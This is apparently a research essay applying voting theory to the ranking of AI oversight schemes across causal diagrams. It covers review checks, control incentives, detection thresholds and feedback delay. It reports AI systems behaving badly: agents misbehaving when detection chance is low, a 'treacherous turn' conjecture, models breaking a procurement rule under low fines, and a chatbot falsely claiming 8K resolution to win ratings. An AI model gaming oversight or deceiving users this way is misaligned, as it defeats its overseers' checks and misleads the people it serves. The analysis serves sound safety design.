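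The dividing value is 80/11, or about 7.3. Lines a and c cross at a height of 50/11, and b comes first somewhere only if it passes above that point. Since b has a slope of −6, it must start above 80/11 to do so. Every scheme then comes first somewhere, so the profile is also single-peaked, by the result described earlier, which *On the Number of Single-Peaked Narcissistic or Single-Crossing Narcissistic Preference Profiles* (2017) credits to Saporiti and Tohmé and to Barberà and Moreno. Single-crossing is enough for a consistent majority ranking, so designers who care about that ranking don't need to know whether b starts above 7.3.

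### Repeated checks bend the line

The argument for linearity fails when one uncertain number appears in several tables. Salmani and Katoen (2023) give a medical example in *Finding an ε-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks*. A patient takes an antigen test and a PCR test for COVID-19, and each test has its own error rates. If the patient takes the antigen test twice instead, the same unknown rates appear in both tables, so they enter the result squared.

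Oversight schemes often repeat a check. Suppose every task contains one serious error, which costs 3 if it gets through, and each check costs 0.5. Let x be the probability that a check misses the error, and suppose that the checks miss independently of each other. Scheme a makes one check and scheme b makes three. If a task is worth 3.5 before these costs, then

V(a, x) = 3 − 3x and V(b, x) = 2 − 3x³,

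and the gap between them is 1 − 3x + 3x³. This is positive at x = 0, negative between about 0.395 and 0.742, and positive again after that. Extra checks are wasted when the first check nearly always works, and they are wasted when all of them nearly always fail. They pay for themselves only in between.

In this set-up, the ranking of two schemes typically reverses twice. If one scheme makes m checks and another makes n, with n larger, the extra checks stop an error with probability xᵐ − xⁿ. This probability is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and has a single peak in between, so after subtracting a fixed extra cost, the difference between the schemes changes sign twice or not at all.

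Three checks by the same model, or by reviewers with the same training, may all miss the same errors. Suppose that the checks succeed or fail together with probability r, and are otherwise independent. An error then gets past scheme b with probability rx + (1 − r)x³, and the gap becomes 1 − 3(1 − r)(x − x³). The largest value of x − x³ is about 0.385, so b does better only if r is below about 0.13. With more overlap than that, one check beats three at every x and there is no reversal. A modeller concerned about the double crossing should therefore first ask how independent the checks are.

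### When two reversals allow a cycle

Add a scheme c under which the system only gives advice, worth 1.2 whatever the quality of the checks. Three equally weighted diagrams are now enough for a cycle:

| x | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.40 | 1.98 | 1.20 | abc |
| 0.62 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.20 | bca |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 1.20 | cab |

The three diagrams share the same graph and differ only in the probability that represents oversight strength. Scheme a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each in two of the three diagrams.

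But the reversals don't necessarily produce a cycle. The ranking bca occurs only for x between 0.60 and about 0.64. If x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, a beats b with 65 percent of the weight, b beats c with 64 percent and a beats c with 60 percent, so the majority ranking is abc. If we replace the advice scheme with one that makes no checks, which is worth 0.5, schemes a and b still swap twice, but the only rankings are abc, bac, acb and cab. Scheme a never comes last, so no choice of weights produces a cycle.

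The difference lies in where c stands when a and b swap. Slinko (2024), in *A combinatorial representation of Arrow's single-peaked domains*, studies curves that may cross more than once and asks whether each pair always crosses at the same level, meaning with the same number of curves above it. When c is worth 1.2, a and b first swap in the top two places, with c below them, and later in the bottom two, with c above. In between, c has to climb past both. On the way it passes through the middle, which gives the ranking bca and completes the trio abc, bca, cab. (Slinko's proof lists abc, bac, cab and cba. These four alone cannot cycle, because c never comes second, so the ranking with c in the middle is essential.)

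For three curves, the condition is exact. As θ varies, neighbours in the ranking swap places one pair at a time, so the six rankings form a ring: abc, bac, bca, cba, cab, acb and back to abc. Any path that visits abc, bca and cab must take at least four consecutive steps around this ring. The first and fourth steps swap the same pair, once at the top of the ranking and once at the bottom. So no weights can produce a cycle if each pair that crosses repeatedly always crosses at the top or always at the bottom. In the example, a fixed value for c permits a cycle only if it lies between about 0.77 and 1.82, the heights at which a and b cross.

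Slinko states the condition for any number of curves and counts levels among all of them. With four or more schemes, that count can mislead. Suppose a family's rankings run through cabd, cbad, bcad, bacd, badc, bdac, dbac and dabc. Schemes a and b swap twice, both times in second and third place, and no other pair swaps more than once. Yet diagrams with the rankings cabd, bcad and dabc produce a cycle among a, b and c. The pair is just below c at the first swap and just below d at the second. Counting levels separately within each set of three schemes fixes the problem.

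### Adding up gaps that each cross once

Most diagrams contain uncertainty besides θ. For instance, the system may face routine or unusual tasks, and V averages over both. A modeller might be able to show that, for each kind of task, the gap between two schemes changes sign at most once, and hope the same holds for the average.

The sum of two functions that never change sign can itself change sign many times. In *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, Quah and Strulovici (2012) give the example of sin(s) + 2, which is always positive, and −2, which is always negative. Their sum is sin(s), which changes sign infinitely many times.

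A function is single-crossing if it can pass from negative to positive but never back. Quah and Strulovici also show that, for two single-crossing functions f and g, every weighted sum with non-negative weights is single-crossing if and only if f and g satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity. This means that from any point where f is positive and g is negative, the ratio −g/f never rises above its value at that point, and the same holds with f and g exchanged. The condition is necessary because if −g/f did rise above its value α at such a point, the sum αf + g would be zero at that point and negative later, which a single-crossing function cannot be after reaching zero.

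The repeated checks fit this pattern. The gap between one check and three is a saving of 1 plus a term for the extra missed errors, −3(x − x³), which is negative for every x strictly between 0 and 1. The size of the second term relative to the saving, 3(x − x³), rises until x is about 0.58 and then falls. The gap can therefore change from positive to negative as this ratio rises and back to positive as it falls. If the ratio only rose or only fell, the gap could change sign at most once.

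With more than two kinds of task, it is enough that every pair of gaps satisfies the condition. The modeller has to check each pair because the condition is not transitive. Quah and Strulovici show that s³ and s² + 1 satisfy it, and so do s² + 1 and e⁻ˢ, but s³ and e⁻ˢ do not. *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) closely links the condition to the standard economic definition of one person being less risk-averse than another.

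The test is often unnecessary. If every gap only rises with θ, so does their average. If every gap is linear in θ, so is their average, even when some gaps rise and others fall. Averaging over task types therefore doesn't require the test in the simple review example, provided that θ appears in only one table for each type.

### Menus that include mixtures

Designers could also mix schemes, for example by applying a to a randomly chosen 70 percent of tasks and b to the rest. In each diagram, the value of this mixture is 0.7 times the value of a plus 0.3 times the value of b. If mixtures are allowed, single-crossing has to hold for every pair of mixtures, not just every pair of the original schemes.

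*Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2022) shows this with three options worth 0, θ² + 1/2 and 2, where θ is a parameter between −1 and 1. Their order never changes, since the middle value stays between 0.5 and 1.5. But an even mixture of the worst and best options is worth 1, so the middle option's value minus the mixture's is θ² − 1/2. The middle option is worth more than the mixture when θ is near −1, less when θ is near 0, and more again when θ is near 1.

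Their main theorem says exactly which families avoid the problem. If the menu contains all mixtures, every pair is single-crossing in the order of θ if and only if the value of each scheme a has the form

V(a, θ) = g₁(a)f₁(θ) + g₂(a)f₂(θ) + h(θ),

where f₁ and f₂ each change sign at most once, in either direction, and are "ratio ordered". The term h(θ) adds the same amount to every scheme in a diagram, so it has no effect on the ranking. What remains is two scores for each scheme, g₁ and g₂, and two weights for each diagram, f₁ and f₂. If f₂ is always positive, ratio ordering means that f₁/f₂ only rises or only falls as θ grows. When the weights can change sign, we can draw (f₁, f₂) as an arrow from the origin. The arrow must keep turning in one direction, by no more than 180 degrees in total. (A further clause covers borderline cases, such as an arrow that shrinks to nothing.)

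Straight lines pass the test because the scores are a line's slope and its value at θ = 0, and the weights are θ and 1, whose ratio only rises. This is expected, since a mixture of lines is a line. The theorem also has a more intuitive version when θ has a smallest and a largest value. After a suitable rescaling within each diagram, every diagram's values are a weighted average of the values in the two extreme diagrams, and the weight shifts steadily from one to the other. In the review example, the extremes are a review that always works and one that always fails, and the weight on the second is θ.

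In the example with θ² + 1/2, the form is right, but the ratio of (θ² + 1/2) to 1 falls and then rises, so the shortcut of using the diagram with the median θ fails. The majority over mixtures is still consistent. Every mixture of the three options is worth some multiple of θ² plus a constant, so if we order the diagrams by θ² instead of θ, the values of any two mixtures cross at most once.

The condition is stricter than that of Quah and Strulovici in one respect, because it must allow negative weights as well as the positive ones used to average over task types. Negative weights arise when two mixtures are compared by subtracting one from the other. For example, every positive combination of the functions θ² + 1/2 and 2 is positive, but some differences change sign twice.

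When the theorem's condition holds and the number of diagrams is odd, majority voting ranks all mixtures the same way the median diagram does. Kartik and colleagues credit Richard Zeckhauser with observing in 1969 that majorities can cycle over lotteries even when they don't cycle over outcomes that are certain. This matters for alignment schemes even if nobody proposes to mix them, because a scheme whose results vary from task to task is a lottery over outcomes.

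Suppose that a task can end in damage (worth 0), be abandoned (worth p), be left half-finished (worth q) or be finished (worth 1). Let θ be the spare capacity of the human staff. With a little more of it, they can complete half-finished tasks, which raises q. With more still, they can also take over abandoned ones, which raises p. Low, medium and high capacity give p = 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and q = 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. Here are three schemes, with invented frequencies for each outcome:

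| Scheme | Damage | Abandoned | Half-finished | Finished | Value at low θ | Value at medium θ | Value at high θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 25% | 35% | 10% | 30% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| b | 30% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| c | 20% | 35% | 25% | 20% | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The rankings are abc, bca and cab, so majority voting produces a cycle. All three diagrams put the four outcomes in the same order and differ only in the values they give the two middle outcomes. The frequencies don't depend on θ, but the values depend on three functions of θ (p, q and the constant 1), which cannot be reduced to the two the theorem allows. A shared order of outcomes therefore doesn't prevent a cycle among schemes that produce those outcomes with different frequencies.

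### Schemes that are settings of one dial

Sometimes the schemes differ only in one number, such as the share of actions that a human reviews. If the designers' value is strictly concave in that number in every diagram, so that each equal increase adds less value than the one before or takes away more, then every ranking is single-peaked in that number. The diagrams can otherwise differ in any way, including in several parameters at once or in their arrows.

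On a strictly concave curve, the value at a middle setting lies above the straight line joining the values at any two settings on either side. It is therefore higher than at least one of them, so the middle setting never ranks last of the three. Elkind and colleagues prove that a ranking is single-peaked on a line exactly when this holds for every three settings, and that checking adjacent settings is enough. A strictly concave curve reaches any given height at most twice, so at most two settings can tie at any value, and breaking the tie either way gives a single-peaked ranking.

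The number of checks is a dial of this kind. With n checks, the value in the earlier example is 3.5 − 0.5n − 3xⁿ. Each extra check catches a fixed fraction of the remaining errors, so its benefit shrinks, but it still subtracts 0.5 from the value. Schemes with zero, one, two and three checks can therefore never produce a cycle, even though some of them swap places twice as x grows. The earlier cycle was possible only because it included the advice scheme, which isn't a setting of this dial.

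But single-peakedness does not make the diagram with the median parameter decisive. Here is the best number of checks in five equally weighted diagrams:

| x | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of checks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At the median x of 0.50, two checks are best. But the best numbers of checks for the five diagrams are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the median best number is one. One check is also the majority winner. It beats no checks by three diagrams to two, and beats both two checks and three checks by four to one. When the schemes are settings on a dial, designers should choose the median of the best settings, not the best setting at the median parameter.

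Strict concavity is a stronger condition than single-peakedness, which requires only that a curve have a single hump. Its advantage is that averaging preserves it. If the value is strictly concave for both routine and unusual tasks, it is strictly concave for any blend of the two, whereas the average of two single-humped curves can have two humps. A modeller who knows only that each curve has one hump therefore needs a further argument to show that the average does too. Quah and Strulovici's condition can supply one, because a smooth curve has a single hump when its slope changes sign only once, from positive to negative.

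Kartik and colleagues consider a dial on which each diagram has an ideal setting θ, and the value of setting d is −|d − θ|ᶻ for some positive power z. The rankings of individual settings are single-peaked at every z. But if the dial can take any value and at least three diagrams have different ideals, the rankings remain single-crossing when mixtures of settings are added only if z = 2.

If value is strictly concave in oversight strength, a mixture of settings is worth less, in every diagram, than the setting at its average. For example, reviewing 20 percent of actions on half the days and 60 percent on the others does worse than reviewing 40 percent every day. The majority winner among the settings does at least as well as that average setting in more than half of the diagrams, so it beats the mixture in those diagrams too. Designers who can choose any setting can therefore ignore mixtures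 without losing the winner. This argument does not always work for the number of checks, because there is no setting between one check and two.

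## When an incentive switches on at a threshold

In the review example, the AI system behaved the same way at every θ, so each scheme's value was linear in θ. Many worries about AI systems instead concern sudden changes in behaviour. A new arrow may let an agent raise its utility by influencing something it previously had no reason to influence. Or the risk of punishment may fall until the agent expects more utility from misbehaving than from behaving well. In either case, the designers' value can jump, and the arguments that rely on linearity no longer apply.

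### Which incentives a graph permits

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results. The lecturer has a reason to control attendance if the expected results would change when attendance responded to a different decision and everything else stayed as it was. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't influence illness and so has no reason of this kind to control it.

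Everitt and colleagues use the term "instrumental control incentive" for an agent's reason to influence a variable because doing so changes the agent's utility. They prove that a graph with one decision permits such an incentive on a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Adding an arrow never removes a path, so if we add arrows one at a time, any control incentive that becomes possible stays possible.

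When a path needs several arrows, the incentive becomes possible only once all of them are in place. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) discusses a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct predictions. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may pull out and make the prediction come true. The path runs from the answer to the state of the world, and from there to the reward. Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle, which flips a coin for every question. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always zero, so the second arrow is missing. On tails, the system is rewarded for accuracy but nobody reads the answer, so the first arrow is missing. If answers leak out on tails, the first arrow returns and the incentive is possible again.

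A graph permits an incentive if at least one choice of probabilities for that graph produces it, though other choices may not. Suppose polarising a user earns a recommender one extra click, and the designers subtract one click from its reward whenever a user becomes polarised. The penalty adds an arrow from the user's opinions to the reward, but it cancels the benefit, so the incentive disappears while the path remains. If the penalty is two clicks, the incentive returns, but it is now an incentive to keep users from becoming polarised.

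The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and many control incentives are harmless. For example, their redesigned recommender maximises predicted clicks, so it has a control incentive on those predictions, which leads it to choose posts the user is likely to enjoy.

### New information can remove an incentive

A variable has value of information if the agent could expect more utility by observing it before deciding. Suppose that X influences Z, that Z and the agent's decision both influence utility, and that the agent observes neither X nor Z. Observing X would help the agent predict Z. Adding an information link, which is an arrow from Z to the decision, removes the value of observing X because X affects utility only through Z. Adding another arrow directly from X to the utility node can restore that value.

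Under the general test, a variable that the decision does not influence can have value of information exactly when, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, it is still connected to a utility node that the decision does influence. Observing the middle of a causal chain breaks the connection, as with Z, whereas observing a common effect of two variables connects them.

Both effects appear in an example adapted from the 2019 paper. A system recommends how many calories a person should eat, and the right amount depends on how active the person is. A fitness tracker's step count depends on this activity and on the tracker's firmware, which depends on who designed it. If the system can't see the step count, knowing the designer doesn't help. If it sees the step count but not the firmware, knowing the designer helps it judge how far to trust the count. If it also sees the firmware,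 knowing the designer no longer helps. The value of knowing the designer therefore switches on when we add the first information link and off when we add the second.

Designers sometimes want an agent to respond to a variable, such as a shutdown button in an example from Everitt and colleagues, and extra information can undermine this too. They show that a graph permits an incentive to respond to a variable exactly when a directed path leads from the variable to the decision after we delete all the useless information links. Suppose the button matters to the agent only because it reveals whether the human wants the agent to stop. If the agent can observe the human's wishes another way, the link from the button is useless and an optimal policy may ignore it. This does no harm if the other observation is accurate, but the designers can no longer rely on the button.

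### From paths to thresholds

To rank alignment schemes, the modeller needs a verdict on each scheme in each diagram. A cautious rule is to treat a scheme as unsafe if the graph permits a control incentive on something the designers want the agent to leave alone, such as the program that grades its work. If every diagram in the family contains all the arrows of the one before it, each scheme switches from safe to unsafe at most once. This follows from the path test. It doesn't hold for verdicts based on information, since a scheme could then go from safe to unsafe and back to safe.

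For example, *MONA* (2025) applies the path test to two ways of training an agent that give it different planning horizons. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on every state and reward from the current step onwards. An agent trained only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval has control incentives on the current state, that reward and the approval, but not on anything later.

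Suppose scheme a trains a system to plan twenty steps ahead, scheme b five steps, and scheme c only the current step. Longer plans accomplish more, so when all three schemes are safe, a performs best, then b, then c. The designers don't know how quickly an action could corrupt the grading program. If the quickest route takes fifty steps, no system plans far enough ahead to use it, and all three schemes are safe. If there is also a ten-step route, a becomes unsafe. A three-step route makes b unsafe as well, and an immediate one makes all three unsafe. Each quicker route adds arrows to the diagram, so the family has four stages.

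### When diagrams only separate safe from unsafe

Suppose the vote uses only these verdicts. Each diagram then ranks the safe schemes above the unsafe ones and leaves ties within both groups. With so many ties, it makes sense to count only the diagrams that separate the two schemes being compared. Scheme x beats y if the diagrams in which only x is safe outweigh those in which only y is safe.

The comparison stays the same if we add the weight of the diagrams in which x and y are both safe to each side. One side is then the total weight of the diagrams in which x is safe, and the other is the total for y. If a is safe in 40 percent of the weight, b in 70 percent and c in 90 percent, then c beats b and both beat a. Since the majority relation orders the schemes by these totals, it cannot cycle.

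The same is true if a win requires more than half of the total weight. Then x beats y only if x is safe in diagrams with more than half of the weight and y is safe in diagrams with less than half, so y cannot beat anything.

This argument works for any set of diagrams. Voting theorists call such two-level rankings dichotomous preferences, and *Conditions for Social Preference Transitivity When Cycle Involved and A Ô-Î Framework* (2022) lists them among the conditions that guarantee a consistent majority for any number of voters. Adding a third level removes the guarantee. If a scheme can also be labelled "doubtful", the diagrams can produce every strict ranking of three schemes, including the three that make a cycle.

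When each scheme has a single threshold, the scheme that becomes unsafe last wins as long as the weights give every stage some plausibility. But a system that never acts would also win, or at least never lose, so designers who want a useful system need a way to break ties between safe schemes.

Some way of breaking the ties always keeps a threshold family single-crossing. *Recovering Single-Crossing Preferences From Approval Ballots* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) reports a theorem about voters whose rankings contain ties. If, ignoring ties, no pair of options swaps and then swaps back along the order of voters, some set of tie-breaks makes the ballots single-crossing. A threshold family meets this condition because the scheme with the later threshold is never ranked below the other. For a family without a known order, the paper's algorithm uses the safe-or-unsafe verdicts to find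 a suitable order, or reports that none exists, in polynomial time. The algorithm settles a question that *Structure in Dichotomous Preferences* (Elkind and Lackner, 2015) left open. But the theorem guarantees only that some tie-breaks work, and the ones designers find natural may not.

### Breaking ties by performance can create a cycle

The obvious tie-break is performance. Return to the four stages above, in which performance runs a, b, c and the schemes become unsafe in that same order. Let five equally plausible diagrams be spread over the stages as follows:

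| Unsafe schemes | Number of diagrams | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | abc |
| a | 2 | bca |
| a and b | 1 | cab |
| a, b and c | 1 | abc |

The majority prefers a to b by 3 to 2, b to c by 4 to 1, and c to a by 3 to 2, so its preferences form a cycle. Scheme a falls below b when a becomes unsafe, and rises back above b when b becomes unsafe too. The repeated checks in the previous section also made two schemes swap places twice, but there the values changed smoothly.

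Only the rankings abc, bca and cab occur here, so a cycle arises exactly when none of them has at least half of the weight. The stage in which every scheme is safe and the stage in which every scheme is unsafe both give the ranking abc, so there is no cycle if their combined weight is at least half. A cycle can arise only when the designers mostly expect some schemes to be safe and others not, but aren't fairly sure which.

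Whether a cycle can occur also depends on the order of the thresholds. For c to rank above the better-performing a, c must be safe and a unsafe. The ranking bca therefore requires a to be the only unsafe scheme, while cab requires a and b to be unsafe and c safe. Both can occur in a threshold family only if a becomes unsafe first, then b, then c. The reverse trio is impossible because it includes cba, where b would have to be both unsafe, to rank below c, and safe, to rank above a. So five of the six possible orders never produce a cycle. If the three thresholds are independent and uniformly distributed over the total weight, the sixth produces a cycle a quarter of the time, so the overall chance is 1 in 24.

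Real thresholds probably depend on performance. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that agents above some level of capability move from gaming an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself. They link this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while weak and turns against its overseers once strong. If the conjecture holds, schemes that produce more capable systems would tend to fail first, which is the order that permits a cycle. Wang and Huang's formal analysis of the conjecture is only partial.

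*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite pattern in coding agents. Weaker and stronger models did almost equally well on the tests they could see. Even the strongest did worse on hidden tests of the same specification, but the drop was much larger for weaker models. If the least capable scheme always fails first, the ranking stays abc at every stage. However, *SpecBench* measured code that fits the visible tests too narrowly, while Wang and Huang are concerned with agents that interfere with the evaluation. A modeller has to establish the order of failure for the kind of failure being modelled.

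### Ranking unsafe schemes from least to most capable

Performance may be the wrong way to compare unsafe schemes, because a capable system that pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than a weak one. If so, unsafe schemes should be ranked with the least capable first, and the rankings at the four stages are abc, bca, cba and cba. Scheme a falls below both b and c when it becomes unsafe, and b later falls below c. No pair swaps back, so the profile is single-crossing. With one, two, one and one diagrams in the four stages, the median diagram has the ranking bca. Majority voting gives the same ranking, with b and c each beating a by 4 to 1 and b beating c by 3 to 2.

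The repair works for any number of schemes and any order of thresholds. Suppose scheme x is more capable than scheme y. Then x ranks above y until x becomes unsafe, and below y from then on, so the two swap only once, regardless of which becomes unsafe first.

Even without thresholds, this way of ranking prevents cycles. Among any three schemes, the most capable comes first in diagrams where it is safe and last in diagrams where it is unsafe. It never comes second, so the profile is value-restricted whatever diagrams the family contains. Barring exact ties, the majority winner is the most capable scheme that is safe in most diagrams by weight, or the least capable scheme if no scheme meets that condition. This is because the most capable scheme beats every other if it is safe in most diagrams by weight, and otherwise loses to every other. If it loses, we can set it aside and repeat the test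 with the next most capable scheme.

The ranking has to reflect V, so designers cannot adopt the repair just because it gives a tidy answer. Suppose the three schemes are worth 3, 2 and 1 when safe. If any failure lowers a scheme's value by 10, they are worth −7, −8 and −9 when unsafe, so performance is the correct tie-break and the cycle is real. If instead a failure makes the system use its abilities against the designers, so that the values become −3, −2 and −1, the repaired ranking is correct.

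Treating all unsafe schemes as equally bad does not always prevent a majority cycle. Suppose three diagrams give abc, two give bca, and two rank c first with a and b tied below it. Ignoring ties, a beats b by 3 to 2, b beats c by 5 to 2, and c beats a by 4 to 3.

### When misbehaviour depends on the chance of punishment

Thresholds also arise in a fixed graph if the agent adapts its behaviour to the strength of oversight. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled crime as a calculation in which an offender compares the gain with the probability and severity of punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this to AI training. A "solver" produces an answer and an "auditor" may check it. The solver gains Ω from misbehaving. If an audit catches it, its reward drops from r_A to r_M. The incentive to behave well is

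audit probability × (r_A − r_M) − Ω.

The solver does better by behaving well when this quantity is positive and by misbehaving when it is negative. Its expected utility is linear in its probability of behaving well, so unless the quantity is exactly zero, its best response is either always to behave well or always to misbehave. "Incentive" here means only that training makes a behaviour more likely, and the model need not reason about rewards.

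To turn this into a family of diagrams, let the chance of detection vary. An agent misbehaves under a scheme if its gain exceeds the detection chance times the penalty. Suppose that the penalty is 10 under every scheme, and that the agent could gain 8 by misbehaving under scheme a, 5 under b and 2 under c, because the better-performing schemes give it more power. It then misbehaves when the detection chance is below 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. If performance decides all ties, five diagrams give the following rankings:

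| Detection chance | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misbehaves under | none | a | a | a and b | a, b and c |
| Ranking | abc | bca | bca | cab | abc |

These are the same five rankings as before, so they produce the same cycle. A penalty of 15 would lower the thresholds to about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. All three schemes would then be safe in the three diagrams with the most detection, and the majority ranking would be abc.

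At a threshold, the agent is indifferent between behaving well and misbehaving, so its own expected utility is continuous there. The designers' value jumps because they care which the agent does.

Behaviour may also stay the same over a wide range of payoffs. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, study the effects of intervening in causal games, which are causal influence diagrams with several agents. In one of their examples, two prisoners each serve two years if both betray each other, and a prisoner who stays silent while the other betrays serves five. Raising the penalty for mutual betrayal gives neither prisoner a reason to stay silent as long as it remains below five years. They also point out that an agent can adapt only to changes it can see before choosing its policy, so the detection chance that matters for the threshold is the one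 the agent expects.

The calculation becomes harder if the auditor responds to incentives too. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, the auditor earns a reward for catching misbehaviour and pays a cost for each audit and each false alarm. When the solver usually behaves well, audits rarely pay off, so the auditor does fewer of them. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides randomise, with

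- audit probability = Ω / (r_A − r_M)
- probability of good behaviour = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost).

Suppose catching misbehaviour earns the auditor 10, an audit costs 1 and a false alarm costs 2. The solver behaves well 75 percent of the time. If the solver gains 2 from misbehaving and the penalty is 10, the auditor checks 20 percent of answers. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate to 10 percent and leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged. In this equilibrium the auditor checks more tempting schemes more often, and none of the schemes has a threshold. The detection chance is an outcome of the game, so a modeller would have to index the family by something else, such as the cost of an audit. As that cost rises, the probability of good behaviour falls linearly.

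Training may never settle at this equilibrium, because it is not stable in general. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this reduced hallucinations in programming tasks by up to 52 percent.

### Whether language models follow the threshold rule

Some language models respond to penalties in roughly this way. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, which was $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. They varied the fine and the chance of an audit so that the expected fine was below, near or well above that $2,400. When the prompt stated the rule as a command, Gemini 3 Flash complied in 34 percent of trials when the expected fine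 was low and in all trials when it was high.

But the rule also predicts violations when the prompt mentions no fine, and ten of the twelve models, including Gemini 3 Flash, then complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that mentioning a fine turns a prohibition into a calculation of costs and benefits. They compare this with a study of daycare centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. Other models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, complied at least 90 percent of the time at every level of enforcement when the prohibition was worded as a command. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so differences of a few points mean little, but Gemini's fall from 100 to 34 percent is far too large to be chance.

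Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8 percent of trials when the rule was worded as a neutral statement and the expected fine was low. Compliance rose to 92 percent when the prompt added that another company had been fined, which fits a threshold that depends on how likely the agent thinks punishment is. Under the same wording and fine, an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9 percent or less in all twelve models. A family indexed only by detection and penalties would not capture the deadline's effect.

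Two other experiments found no deterrent effect. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), language-model agents competed for points by posting content, some of it harmful, and their posts could be removed. They chose harmful content 63.3 percent of the time after a removal and 34.5 percent after a round without one. Some of this difference may arise because the agents that post the most harmful content also have the most posts removed. A bigger problem for the threshold rule is that nine of the ten agents in a tournament would have scored higher without their harmful choices. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared agents with people in a game where players contribute tokens and can sometimes punish each other. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens, while the agents' fell by between 0.25 and 2.32.

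The results for Gemini 3 Flash matter most for voting over diagrams because a scheme that relies on such a model can go from safe to unsafe and back to safe as the expected fine rises from zero. The profile may then not be single-crossing when the diagrams are ordered by fine, so the diagram with the median fine may give the wrong ranking. Designers can still choose the most capable scheme that is safe in most diagrams, provided that more capable systems do more damage when they fail, because that rule does not require each scheme to switch between safe and unsafe only once.

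## Feedback timing and other cases where two things change at once

A family with one parameter can still vary in two ways at once. In the reward-modelling diagram of Everitt and colleagues, a person's feedback on an AI system depends on the states and actions up to that point. If the person waits k steps before judging an action, the feedback also depends on the next k states, which show how the action turned out. But it depends on k further actions too, which the system can use to influence the person before the judgement. The delay k therefore affects both the information in the feedback, I(k), and the system's influence over the person, T(k).

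### What a longer delay does

The argument for waiting is that people can misjudge an answer if they rate it before its consequences appear, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a chatbot that helps a customer choose among three products. Only the chatbot could see every product's features. A second language model played the customer and rated the chatbot. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's benefit fell below zero. In one case the trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the rater first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

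These results support the idea that I(k) rises, but also suggest that T(k) can fall. Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on the customer's prediction of the outcome, and that the chatbot can distort this prediction. The chatbot does not have the same control over the outcome itself.

On the other hand, a delay gives the system more time to change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers judging everything a system did by the preferences the person holds at the end, and warns that this leaves the system free to shape those preferences. The paper also notes that planning further ahead lets a system use kinds of influence that take several steps, or that lower reward at first and raise it later. But planning ahead can also reveal the drawbacks of influence. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows clickbait,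 whereas one that looks further may avoid it because clickbait erodes the user's trust. T(k) might therefore rise or fall with the delay, or do one and then the other.

### A cycle from a single delay parameter

The majority can cycle even if both quantities rise steadily. For illustration, let information be I(k) = k and influence be T(k) = k². Influence grows faster here, perhaps because the system can build on influence it already has. Scheme a makes little use of feedback, scheme b relies on it heavily, and scheme c uses almost as much as b but limits the system's contact with the judge.

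| Scheme | V | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 + 1.5k − 1.5k² | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| b | 2 + 7.5k − 4.5k² | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| c | 1 + 6k − 3k² | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Ranking | | abc | bca | cab |

With equal weights, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each in two of the three diagrams. If k can take any value, the family passes through all six rankings as the delay grows: abc, bac, bca, cba, cab and acb. Schemes a and b swap at delays of about 0.18 and 1.82, and a and c swap at about 0.54 and 2.46.

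### Schemes with the same starting value

A simple condition prevents this, and it takes only a short derivation. Write each scheme's value as

V(x, k) = α(x) + β(x)I(k) − γ(x)T(k),

where α(x) is the scheme's starting value, β(x) is what it gains from information and γ(x) is what it loses to influence. If all the schemes have the same α, the gap between x and y is

I(k) × [β(x) − β(y) − (γ(x) − γ(y)) × T(k)/I(k)].

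The gap has the same sign as the bracket at any delay where I(k) is above zero. If T/I steadily rises or steadily falls with the delay, the bracket never changes direction, so the ranking of each pair of schemes reverses at most once. The profile is then single-crossing in the order of k, and the majority ranking is the ranking at the median delay. This is the ratio ordering described earlier for oversight strength, with I and T as the two weights.

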